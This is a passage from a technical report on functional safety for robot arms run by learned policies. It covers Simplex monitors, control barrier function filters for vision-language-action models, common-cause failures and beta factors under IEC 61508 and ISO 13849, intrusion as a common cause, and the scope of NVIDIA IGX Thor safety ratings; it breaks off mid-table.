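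The same conflict appears with robot arms. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi in which a learned planner moved a workpiece in simulation while a person entered the workspace. Across 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure around the planner raised the share of runs that ended safely, and combining them raised it further. The measures also interrupted some runs that the planner would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable, but a factory manager who is behind schedule may not.

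### Checking a plan instead of proving the backup controller

The original design needs a backup controller proved safe and a recoverable set calculated in advance. That set is hard to calculate for an arm with six or seven joints, a load and several obstacles, so engineers often use a small, cautious approximation that would trigger the backup controller far too frequently.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check while the machine is running. In each control cycle:

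1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup controller extends the command into a plan. For an arm, this could be the proposed movement followed by braking to a standstill.
3. The decision logic simulates the plan on a model of the machine, including the disturbances that the model allows for.
4. If the plan keeps every limit, and its last command can continue safely for ever, the decision logic stores the plan and executes its first command.
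5. Otherwise the decision logic discards the new plan and executes the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

In the safety proof, the machine starts with a safe plan in storage, and the decision logic only replaces it with another safe plan, so one is always available. If the simulation takes too long, the decision logic abandons it and continues with the stored plan. A wrong or missing proposal from either controller reduces performance but not safety.

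In one test, Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, steered by imperfect neural networks. The networks alone caused a collision, while the checked version kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

The proof now depends on the model and the program that checks the plan. If an arm holds a 10-kilogram load that the model omits, the arm may brake more slowly than in the simulation, and a plan that passed the check can still break a limit. Adhikary and Dey (2026) raise a different objection in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, which is that existing designs for backup controllers set no real-time deadline for bringing the machine back on course.

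### Simplex experiments with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, implemented the Simplex architecture on two machines controlled by neural networks. In both, a single chip ran two isolated virtual machines. One contained the neural network. The other read the safety-related sensors, ran the monitor and the backup controller, and sent the commands to the motors, so the network had no direct access to them.

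The first machine was a pendulum on a rotating arm. Cutting the power would let the pole fall, so the monitor needs a working backup controller. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state x: two angles and the speeds at which they change. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional counterpart of an egg shape, which consists of all states with

xᵀPx < 1

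The matrix P was chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while the backup controller could still recover from every state inside it. The expression is zero when the pole is perfectly balanced and approaches 1 near the edge. The monitor switches to the backup controller when the value reaches 1. It returns control to the network only when the value falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

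When the researchers pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which restored the balance, and the network resumed. The monitor also switches when the network's output is late. That could easily happen, since the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The theory requires the monitor to predict the next state, but the researchers' monitor tested only the present one, so a single bad command could in principle have carried the pendulum out of the recoverable set. They never saw this happen, and they argue that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set. They also varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent and found no unrecoverable states among those they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the points in between are recoverable.

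The second machine was a wheeled rover driving along a corridor. The monitor used distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and three zones around obstacles. The outer zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second and the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second. The inner zone triggered a stop, which a person had to acknowledge. The researchers chose the two speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

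The rover approached a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second and stopped before reaching it. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones limited the rover's speed and it still reached its goal.

However, the safety argument for the side zones depends on the network, the component they are meant to guard against. The researchers made the zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The successful run at up to 2 metres per second is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough.

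Both networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores, so the experiments don't show how well the isolation would hold next to a large policy on a GPU. Three authors are also affiliated with Accelerat, which makes the isolation software.

### The control barrier function

Switching is abrupt, and frequent switching wears out motors and interrupts the task. A safety filter corrects commands gradually, usually with a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h approaches zero:

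ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses.

For the gripper in front of the safety plane, the simplest choice is h = d, its distance from the plane. If the filter sends the gripper towards the plane at speed u, the distance shrinks at that rate, so ḣ = −u. The condition becomes u ≤ αd. Among all speeds that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command, which we can call p:

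minimise (u − p)² subject to u ≤ αd

The solution is the smaller of p and αd. Suppose α is 5 per second and the policy always commands 1 metre per second. At 30 centimetres the filter's limit is 1.5 metres per second, so the command passes unchanged. The filter reduces it to 0.5 metres per second at 10 centimetres and to 0.1 at 2 centimetres. The gripper keeps approaching the plane but never reaches it.

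The filter does not change movement parallel to the plane, because such movement does not affect d. A real arm has several joints and many constraints, but the problem has the same form. The command is a list of joint speeds, and the filter minimises the squared difference between this list and the policy's, subject to constraints that are linear in the joint speeds. This is a quadratic program, and standard software solves a small one in well under a millisecond.

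The example assumes that the arm reaches each commanded speed instantly. With α = 20, the filter would allow 1 metre per second until the gripper was 5 centimetres from the plane. An arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 centimetres to stop from that speed, even without any delay, so it would overshoot the plane even if the filter solved every problem correctly.

A designer can avoid this by including the braking distance in the function: h = d − v²/(2a). The filter then has to choose an acceleration w, counted as positive towards the plane. The distance shrinks at speed v and the braking distance grows at rate vw/a, so ḣ = −v − vw/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for w gives

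w ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero and the filter requires −a, which is full braking, just as a monitor that stops the arm would. Farther from the edge, the filter intervenes more gently.

### Two filters for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a filter behind π0.5, a general-purpose VLA. A separate vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software fits one ellipsoid around these points and another around the gripper, and h is the distance between the two. Because there is only one constraint, the calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step on a computer with an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

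The team also built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 1,600 episodes in which household objects stand close to the target or in the robot's path. The filter raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 avoided collisions from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. The share of completed tasks rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the robot less often knocked over objects that then blocked its way. When the filter and policy could move the gripper but not turn it, the robot avoided collisions in 77.9 per cent of the filtered episodes.

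This filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extends the protection to the whole arm and the object it holds. The software divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter uses this function as h and checks it at 679 points spread over the arm and the held object.

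Resolution was the main difficulty. With cells of 1 centimetre throughout the workspace, one update took 262 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, far too slow for a moving person. The team used 3-centimetre cells for most of the space and 1-centimetre cells around the task, which cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds. They then ran both filters on SafeLIBERO under a common set of rules:

| Set-up | Free of collisions | Task completed | Completed without collision |
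|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA, as re-run by Wilkinson and colleagues | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The full-body filter had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks. In tasks that varied the object to pick up, it lowered the completion rate from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Some of these failures occurred because the filter kept the robot away from something the policy was directing it to grasp. Hu and colleagues observed that a filter can also push the robot into positions that were absent from the policy's training.

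Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter on a Franka FR3 arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. They trained the policy on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. In one continuous trial, the arm finished the task twice while a person and a ball kept entering the workspace, and h stayed positive throughout.

### A mathematical guarantee and a safety rating

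Both teams prove that their filter prevents collisions under stated assumptions. The proofs don't establish a performance level, which describes how rarely a safety function fails dangerously and how rigorously engineers developed it. For example, they give no failure rate for the computer that runs the filter.

The proofs assume accurate obstacle positions. Hu and colleagues require their ellipsoid to enclose the whole obstacle, but their software discards the farthest 20 per cent of the measured points to remove errors. They list overly aggressive filtering as one cause of the remaining collisions. Other collisions happened because the vision-language model or the detector picked the wrong object. In their general design, the safety filter also receives visual features from the policy, so one mistake can affect both.

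VLPSA still collided in 8.8 per cent of episodes in simulation, even with noise-free sensors. It cannot avoid an obstacle that no camera has seen. The hardware version clears the map inside the box that a neural network draws around the target, so that the arm can grasp it. This could also erase a hand reaching for the same object. The map updates 40 times per second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 5 centimetres between updates. If a hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat, no permitted command satisfies the constraint.

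The proofs also assume that the robot moves as the model predicts. Both filters choose speeds and rely on the motor controller to follow them closely. Wilkinson and colleagues found that this assumption can fail once the simulated arm touches something, and tracking errors can then push the arm further into the obstacle. A heavy load or a worn brake could have a similar effect on a real arm.

Finally, a computer has to solve the filter's problem in every cycle. An RTX 4090 and the software around it have no safety rating. If the filter's program hangs, the robot may repeat its last command or receive the policy's commands unfiltered, depending on how the engineers connected the parts. If the filter shares a GPU with the policy, a driver crash can stop both.

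These objections do not apply to every filter. A certified controller could run the one-line version for a fixed safety plane, because it needs only joint sensors and a known braking rate. Universal Robots' arms already slow down before they reach such a plane. The camera-based versions are useful above the certified controller, where they prevent many collisions with objects and make emergency braking less frequent. But an engineer has to set the certified speed and force limits as if the filter were not there.

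## Independence and common-cause failures

The second premise is that whatever makes the policy or its computer misbehave does not also disable the certified controller. Suppose a power converter fails and puts 24 volts on a 5-volt line. The policy's computer fails, and the motion controller keeps executing the last command it received. If the certified controller draws power from the same line, the surge can also burn out the transistors it uses to keep the drives enabled. Transistors often fail in the conducting state, so the drives may stay enabled and the certified controller may be unable to stop the arm. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables two parts assumed to be independent.

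### What independence means

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. Their probabilities then multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two independent controllers are each out of action for one hour in a thousand, both are out together for one hour in a million. If the same event always disables both, they are out together for one hour in a thousand, the same as a single controller.

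Redundancy, diversity and freedom from interference are related to independence, but none of them guarantees it. Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the job. Two identical safety channels are redundant, but a bug in the program they both run disables both. Diversity means doing the job in different ways, for example with processors from two manufacturers, but both processors may still depend on one power supply. Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part cannot spread to another. It prevents a crashed policy from overwriting the certified controller's memory, but lightning can still destroy both computers.

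In the final draft of IEC 61508-1, IEC (1997) set strict conditions for treating several protective systems as independent. They must:

- work in totally different ways;
- use different types of equipment;
- share no part, service or supply whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously;
- share no operating, maintenance or test procedures;
- stand far enough apart that a foreseeable failure does not reach the others.

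A designer who cannot meet all five must show by analysis that the probability of a joint failure is low enough compared with the required safety integrity. The draft requires an ordinary control system, such as the one that moves the robot, only to be "separate and independent" from the safety systems.

A learned policy and a certified controller easily meet the first condition, since the policy computes movements from images and the controller compares joint readings with fixed limits. They often do not meet the conditions on shared supplies and procedures.

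### The beta factor

A robot's certified controller usually has two channels, which must not fail together. The controller as a whole must also not fail together with the computer that runs the learned policy. The standard calculation covers failures shared by the two channels.

Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) finds any failed channel, which is then repaired. The standard for electrical drives requires a test at least once a year for PL d with Category 3, according to *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to ISO 13849 from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers.

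A given channel fails during the year with a probability of about λT, or 0.0088. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same year with a probability of (λT)², or about 0.000077. Dividing by the hours in a year gives the rate at which the pair fails by chance:

λ²T = 10⁻¹² × 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The beta-factor model accounts for common causes by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's dangerous failures comes from events that disable both channels. If each channel has a dangerous failure rate of λ, these events add βλ to the system's dangerous failure rate. The model treats the remaining failures, at a rate of (1 − β)λ per channel, as independent.

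| β | Both fail by chance | Both fail from a common cause | Total per hour | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 114 times |
| 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |

Even at 2 per cent, common causes account for most of the joint failures, and testing more often hardly helps. Hauke and colleagues report that one test per eight-hour shift has worked well for electronics in Category 3. Testing that often would cut the chance failures in the example by a factor of about a thousand, but the common-cause rate would stay at 2 × 10⁻⁸. They write that a β of 10 per cent or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy. The loss is slightly smaller in the example, where a factor of nine remains out of 114.

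Field data suggest that engineers have set β too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and derived values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the type of equipment. The industry's data handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. Of 279 dangerous undetected failures in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to a common-cause event.

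Valves and gas detectors age differently from circuit boards, so these values do not carry over to robots. The values also varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause events in some equipment types. But a β of 15 per cent in the example would raise the total to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than five times the result at 2 per cent.

### How the standards score common causes

Hardly anyone has the data to measure β for a new controller. ISO 13849-1 replaces the measurement with a checklist, which Hauke and colleagues reproduce from the 2015 edition:

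| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against electromagnetic interference or contamination | 25 |
| Different technology, design or physical principles in the channels | 20 |
| Physical separation between the channels' signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overload, such as excess voltage | 15 |
| Protection against heat, vibration and other environmental conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
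| Analysis of possible common causes during development | 5 |
| Training for designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

Designers get either all the points for a measure or none. A controller in Category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 points, which the standard's simplified calculation equates with a β of 2 per cent. In the 2023 edition, common-cause failure is still a factor in evaluating each category (ISO, 2023).

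Two channels of identical design, with no physical separation between their signal paths, lose 35 points but still reach the 65-point threshold if they earn all the others. A controller can also pass without the 25 points for electromagnetic interference. A pass therefore does not show which common causes the channels can withstand, so an engineer who wants to put the controller next to a high-power GPU has to check the individual items.

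Annex D of IEC 61508-6 (IEC, 1997) provides a finer method, with tables for estimating β and a way to calculate the resulting probability of failure. The engineer scores the design on separation, diversity, complexity, procedures, training and environmental testing. The total leads to a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and actuators. Fast automatic tests improve the score because a common cause such as rising heat may destroy one channel before the other, and a fast test can detect the first failure in time to stop the machine.

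If a controller has only one channel, as the new edition of ISO 10218 permits at PL d, a single event can disable the whole safety function, regardless of the score.

### When one event disables the protection and creates the need for it

The beta factor describes channels that perform the same function, so the probability that the policy and the certified controller both fail has to be calculated another way, because their functions differ.

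Suppose the robot would cross a safety limit D times per hour if nothing stopped it, and that this happens often. If the certified controller has failed undetected, the next such demand soon leads to a dangerous movement. The rate of dangerous movements is therefore about equal to the controller's own failure rate, PFH. Shared causes add a second term:

rate of dangerous movements ≈ PFH + cD

Here c is the fraction of demands whose cause also disables the certified controller. If the controller has a PFH of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper bound that Universal Robots gives for its safety functions, and the policy would cross a limit once an hour, the rate of dangerous movements doubles when one demand in 5.6 million has a cause that also disables the controller. If the policy would cross a limit once a week, the rate doubles when one demand in 33,000 has such a cause.

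Nobody can confirm such small fractions by testing, so an engineer has to find everything that connects the two computers and either remove it or show that its failure stops the robot.

A policy that reaches for the wrong object because of a gap in its training does not affect the certified controller's circuits. As long as the controller takes no data from the policy, c is practically zero for such errors, which are probably the most common. The danger comes from faults in the computer or its surroundings, and from mistakes by the people who maintain both systems.

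### What the two controllers may share

Sharing a resource is dangerous when the motors keep their power while the certified controller gets the wrong voltage, time or software. If a common power supply fails completely, however, the drives lose their enabling signal, the brakes close and the arm stops. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, European machinery law requires that a loss of power create no hazard.

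| Shared resource | How one event can defeat both | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A jump in GPU load pulls the voltage down, and the safety processor miscalculates | Separate converters, and a monitor that stops the robot if the voltage leaves its range |
| Ground | Heavy current in a shared return wire shifts the reference voltage, and an input reads "stop" as "run" | Separate return wires and electrically isolated signals |
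| Cooling | A fan fails under full GPU load, and both safety channels overheat | A separate path for the heat, and a sensor that stops the robot below the rated temperature |
| Enclosure | Leaking coolant or metal dust reaches both circuit boards | Separate sealed compartments |
| Clock | A faulty oscillator makes both computers measure time wrongly | A second oscillator in the certified controller, and a comparison of the two |
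| Network | The policy's computer floods the network, and stop messages arrive late | Numbered messages with checksums and a time limit, after which the robot stops |
| Configuration tool | An engineer loads another robot's project file into both controllers | A second person who compares the values stored in the controller with the risk assessment |
| Update mechanism | One package installs faulty software on both | Separate packages, and a test of the safety functions before the robot restarts |
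| Credentials | One stolen password opens both | Separate accounts, and a physical key for safety settings |
| Design team | The same people make the same wrong assumption twice | Separate specifications, and a reviewer who worked on neither |

A partial failure can be worse than a total one, as when a clock runs at the wrong rate instead of stopping. A certified controller calculates speed by dividing the distance a joint has moved by the time between two readings. If its oscillator runs 25 per cent fast, the controller reads the joint every 8 milliseconds but calculates as if 10 had passed. It then underestimates every speed by a fifth, and a limit of 0.25 metres per second lets the tool move at 0.31. If the oscillator runs 20 per cent slow, the controller overestimates speeds, which is safe, but a time limit of 100 milliseconds lasts 125. Comparing the two computers' clocks won't detect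 either error if both use the same oscillator.

The draft of IEC 61508-2 (IEC, 1999) gives clocks, ventilation and communication their own tables of measures, as it does sensors and actuators, so an assessor will ask about them. Electronics engineers pay less attention to the human causes in the last few rows of the table, although people cause many shared failures. Hauge and colleagues list operation, maintenance and modification as one of three main groups of common causes, alongside design and environment.

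A shared design team can undo the benefit of different hardware. Suppose the team believes that a crashed policy stops sending commands. They program the motion controller to brake when commands stop, and they set the certified controller's limits on the assumption that the arm will already be slowing down. But a hung program may keep repeating its last command, in which case the motion controller won't brake and the certified controller's limits will be based on a false assumption. Using processors from two manufacturers doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the specification that both controllers follow.

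### Four degrees of separation

How many of these resources the two controllers share depends mainly on where the engineer puts the certified one.

| Arrangement | What they still share | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate boxes | The incoming supply, the cabinet, networks and people | That no surge or message from outside can disable the protection |
| Safety processor on the same board | Also the board's supply, ground and temperature | That no fault elsewhere on the board can damage or mislead the processor |
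| Safety island on the same chip | Also the silicon, the package and some internal connections | That the island has its own power and clock domains and detects its own faults |
| Partitions under a hypervisor | Also memory, caches, often a clock, and the hypervisor | That the hypervisor is correct and guarantees the safety software enough computing time |

When the safety controller and the GPU are in separate boxes, the argument for their independence is mostly about cables, which an assessor can inspect. Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) describes a trend towards integration, which makes the electronics smaller and cheaper. An integrated chip needs isolated power and clock domains for its different cores, built-in diagnostics and freedom from interference.

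A safety island is a separate safety processor on the same chip as the main processors and the GPU. NVIDIA, among others, sells robot computers with one. The island can keep working when the operating system on the main processors crashes. However, a crack in the chip or a short circuit in the package may affect the island along with everything else on the chip, so designers usually add an external circuit that can cut drive power.

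Texas Instruments' *Dual integrated safety controllers* (2022) describes a design that avoids part of this problem. One safety channel runs in the robot's central compute processor and the other in its communication processor, with no external safety controller. Each channel shares a chip with ordinary software, but the failure of one chip disables only one channel. A surge on a shared power supply or a bug in shared software could still disable both.

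A hypervisor is a small program that runs below the operating systems and gives each a fixed part of the computer. Nesti and colleagues used one for their pendulum and rover. They argue that a second computer is unsuitable for some autonomous machines because of its size, weight and power consumption. That argument is good for a drone or a small rover, but much weaker for an arm bolted to the floor next to a control cabinet.

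Partitions can interfere even if neither can write to the other's memory. A large network constantly fetches its parameters through the memory bus, and the safety program has to wait if it needs data at the same time. The network's data also displaces the safety program's data from the cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor cores, so the safety program has to fetch its data again from slower memory. A calculation that took 1 millisecond in the laboratory may then take 3 milliseconds and miss its deadline, without any fault in the hardware or the program.

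Nesti and colleagues dealt with both effects. Their hypervisor divides the cache between the partitions and reserves a share of the memory bandwidth for each. It also monitors the partitions from outside and can shut down one that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted copy. These measures limit interference but don't protect against a defect in the hypervisor or a fault in the chip's power supply.

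Each step towards integration thus requires more evidence. That evidence also becomes outdated sooner, because a new chip or hypervisor version can invalidate it, whereas updating the policy's computer does not change a cable between two boxes.

### The ordinary control system as a source of demands

IEC 61508 calls the machine the "equipment under control" and treats failures of its uncertified control system as demands on the safety system. On a robot with a learned policy, that control system includes both the motion controller and the policy.

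In clause 7.5.2.4 of the 1997 draft, IEC lets a designer leave the control system outside the safety-related part on four conditions:

- The designer supports the dangerous failure rate claimed for it with operating experience from a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.
- The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 11 years.
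- The designer identifies all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and takes them into account.
- The control system is separate from and independent of the safety systems.

If any condition is not met, the control system becomes safety-related and must meet the requirements for the corresponding SIL. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, finds the same rule in clauses 7.5.2.5 and 7.5.2.6 of the 2010 edition, which applies the 10⁻⁵ limit to each individual function of the control system.

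Brown (2000), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* that the limit stops designers from weakening the requirements on the safety system by claiming that the control system will rarely cause a demand on it. Suppose society tolerates a certain accident at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours. If the control system causes demands at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the safety function may fail on one demand in a hundred. If the designer could claim 10⁻⁶, it might fail on one in ten, and a claim of 10⁻⁷ would make the safety function unnecessary.

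This rule limits only the claim made about a learned policy, not how unreliable the policy may actually be. But a designer cannot simply adopt the limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour as a default value. To support it with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running around the clock could collect these in 125 days if nobody changed the policy or the application during that time, but developers tend to update learned policies more often than that.

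It's more realistic to assume frequent demands. According to Brown, a safety function that has to act more than once a year operates in high-demand mode, so its target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Manufacturers already rate the safety functions of robot arms this way. Designers therefore lose little by assuming that the policy constantly reaches the limits, apart from interruptions to the work.

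Nobody can list all the ways a trained network might fail, so the designer meets the third condition by analysing the network's output instead. The interface to the motion controller accepts a limited range of setpoints, and the designer assumes that the policy may send any sequence of them at the worst moment. This analysis also covers future versions of the policy, as long as the interface and the rest of the robot stay the same.

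The rule also applies to the common sales argument that a cheaper scanner is enough because the policy has learned to avoid people. This argument credits the policy with reducing risk. If the argument depends on a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the policy becomes safety-related and has to meet requirements that no large learned policy can currently meet. Machine builders have even less room to make this argument, because IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a guide to safety-related control systems, does not count the basic control system as a measure that reduces risk.

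In some robots, the learned policy cannot be kept outside the safety functions. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, points out that control functions fall within functional safety if safety depends on their continuous operation. If a learned policy keeps a humanoid upright and a fall could injure someone, balancing is a safety function, even with a separate controller that only cuts power.

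### Intrusion as a common cause

The analysis so far covers only accidental failures. In the formula above, c is the fraction of demands whose cause also disables the certified controller, and good separation can make c tiny. An attacker who wants to hurt somebody tries to raise c to one by disabling the certified controller before commanding the dangerous movement.

The policy's computer is a good place to start. Nesti and colleagues note that neural networks typically run on Linux and on frameworks such as PyTorch, with large amounts of code and many third-party libraries that nobody wrote to security or safety standards. An attack might proceed as follows:

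1. The attacker exploits a flaw in a library that processes camera images and gains control of the policy's computer.
2. On that computer, the attacker finds the stored password for the robot's configuration tool.
3. The attacker uses the network to raise the certified speed limit from 0.25 to 2 metres per second.
4. The attacker sends fast movements in place of the policy's commands.

No component has failed. The certified controller correctly enforces the limit it now holds, its PFH is unchanged, and its automatic tests detect no fault. The measures that score points for separation and diversity do not help either, because both safety channels accept the new setting.

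Such an attack, like a mistyped speed limit, can't be assigned an hourly rate. Its probability depends on what the attacker wants and knows, and it can jump overnight when a flaw becomes public. The same method works on every robot with the same software, so a fleet of a thousand could all fail the same afternoon.

The functional safety standards only partly address cybersecurity. Fowler reports that IEC 61508 requires hazard analysis to cover malevolent or unauthorised action. But IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the current edition of IEC 62061, leaves specific security measures to a separate technical report. A controller can therefore have a valid SIL even if its assessor never tried to break into it. According to Lundteigen, the EU Machinery Regulation will introduce new cybersecurity rules in addition to the clauses in ISO 10218.

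The most effective defences block the third step in the chain. The certified controller can send its status to the policy's computer over a one-way link. If engineers still need to change the limits, the controller can require someone to turn a key on the machine. An attacker on the network may still make the robot move erratically or stop, but only within the limits already in force.

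## What safety claims for GPU computing platforms cover

A designer who wants to run the policy and the certified controller on one chip needs safety evidence for that chip. NVIDIA offers some for IGX Thor, an industrial computer whose main chip combines a GPU, 14 processor cores and a safety island. NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026, which provides safety software and an inspection programme for the computer. The software's base layer, Halos Core, collects error reports from the hardware and separates safety programs from other programs. The first customer, Agility, is building IGX Thor and Halos Core into the system that detects people near its humanoid robot Digit.

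The SIL 2 and SIL 3 labels that NVIDIA gives IGX Thor describe the chip's hardware and how NVIDIA's engineers developed it, whereas a SIL label on a robot arm's data sheet describes how reliably the arm stops when it crosses a limit.

### Four claims about one computer

NVIDIA's June 2026 product brief gives most ratings in terms of both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which run from A to D.

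| Subject | NVIDIA's claim | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Development process of the chip and of Halos Core | Compliant with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, compatible up to SIL 3 | Design mistakes |
| Hardware of the whole chip | Meets ASIL B, compatible up to SIL 2 | Chance faults |
| Hardware of the safety island | Compatible up to SIL 3 | Chance faults in the island |
| Safety microcontroller on the carrier board | No level stated | Watches for faults from outside the chip |

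The process claim covers how NVIDIA's engineers write requirements, review designs and control changes. A good process makes design mistakes rarer, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, and a chip developed this way can still fail as it ages.

The hardware claims depend on how many faults the chip can detect. IEC 61508 uses the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or caught by diagnostics:

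SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Here λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics miss. A complex chip without a second channel needs a safe failure fraction of at least 90 per cent for SIL 2 and 99 per cent for SIL 3. ISO 26262 has a similar measure, with thresholds of 90 per cent for ASIL B and 99 per cent for ASIL D, so NVIDIA's pairing of ASIL B with SIL 2 is plausible. If a chip had one failure per million hours, a fraction of 90 per cent would leave one dangerous undetected failure per ten million hours. The public brief contains no such rates and refers customers to a safety manual and a failure analysis.

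The hardware level has fallen since NVIDIA's Xavier chip. In 2020, the German testing company TÜV SÜD found that Xavier met ASIL C for random hardware faults, according to NVIDIA's *Safe Travels*. Its successor, Orin, reached ASIL B, according to NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*. Thor also reaches ASIL B. The process level stayed at ASIL D throughout, so a buyer who looks only at the highest ASIL rating would miss the change.

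The safety island has redundant processors and its own memory, power rail and clocks, but it is not completely isolated from the rest of the chip. In NVIDIA's car software, the island and the main processors exchange data through a shared area of main memory, according to the company's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. If a robot uses the same route, the island's software has to check every message as if a faulty program had written it.

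The safety microcontroller is a separate chip, so it can still react when the whole main chip fails. It is on the carrier board, and the T5000 module contains only the safety island, so a company that designs its own board has to add the microcontroller. The same carrier board also accepts NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module, according to an NVIDIA article on the IGX Thor family, but NVIDIA doesn't support functional safety on Jetson Thor. Someone could therefore swap the modules during a repair, without changing any cables, and lose the safety support.

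Safety claims are also easy to misread at the upper end of the range. The IGX T7000 board can take a separate graphics card, which supplies 63 per cent of the total AI computing power and would be an obvious place to run a large policy. The product brief gives hardware safety levels for the Thor chip but none for the card.

None of these claims rates the policy, because a task such as putting a cup in a basket is not a safety function. A safety function that uses the platform does not automatically get the platform's level either. Suppose a person-detection function uses a camera with a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a computer with 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a drive with 4 × 10⁻⁷. Each rate is within the SIL 2 range, but they add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1.

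### How the chip detects its own faults

Suppose a cosmic particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the policy's trained parameters. NVIDIA describes the reporting path in NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting*, a manual for the car version of the older Orin chip. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The GPU reads the parameter, and the memory controller checks it against extra bits stored with the data.
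2. The controller corrects a single wrong bit. If two bits are wrong, it can only report that the data are bad.
3. Circuits that collect error signals interrupt the processor in the safety island.
4. The island's software reports the failure to the microcontroller over a serial link and through a separate error pin.
5. The microcontroller starts the reaction that the robot's designer has chosen, such as a protective stop.

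Steps 1 and 2 rely on an error-correcting code (ECC). A common version stores eight check bits with every 64 data bits. Seven each record whether a different group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single wrong bit changes the count in a unique combination of groups, which identifies the bit. The eighth records whether all the other bits together contain an odd or even number of ones, which distinguishes one error from two.

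The serial link adds hardly any delay. For Thor, NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps* specifies 5 million bits per second and 32-bit words, so one word takes 6.4 microseconds. Detection time matters far more and differs greatly between mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it detects | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Flipped bits in stored data | At the next read | A wrong result that the GPU stored correctly |
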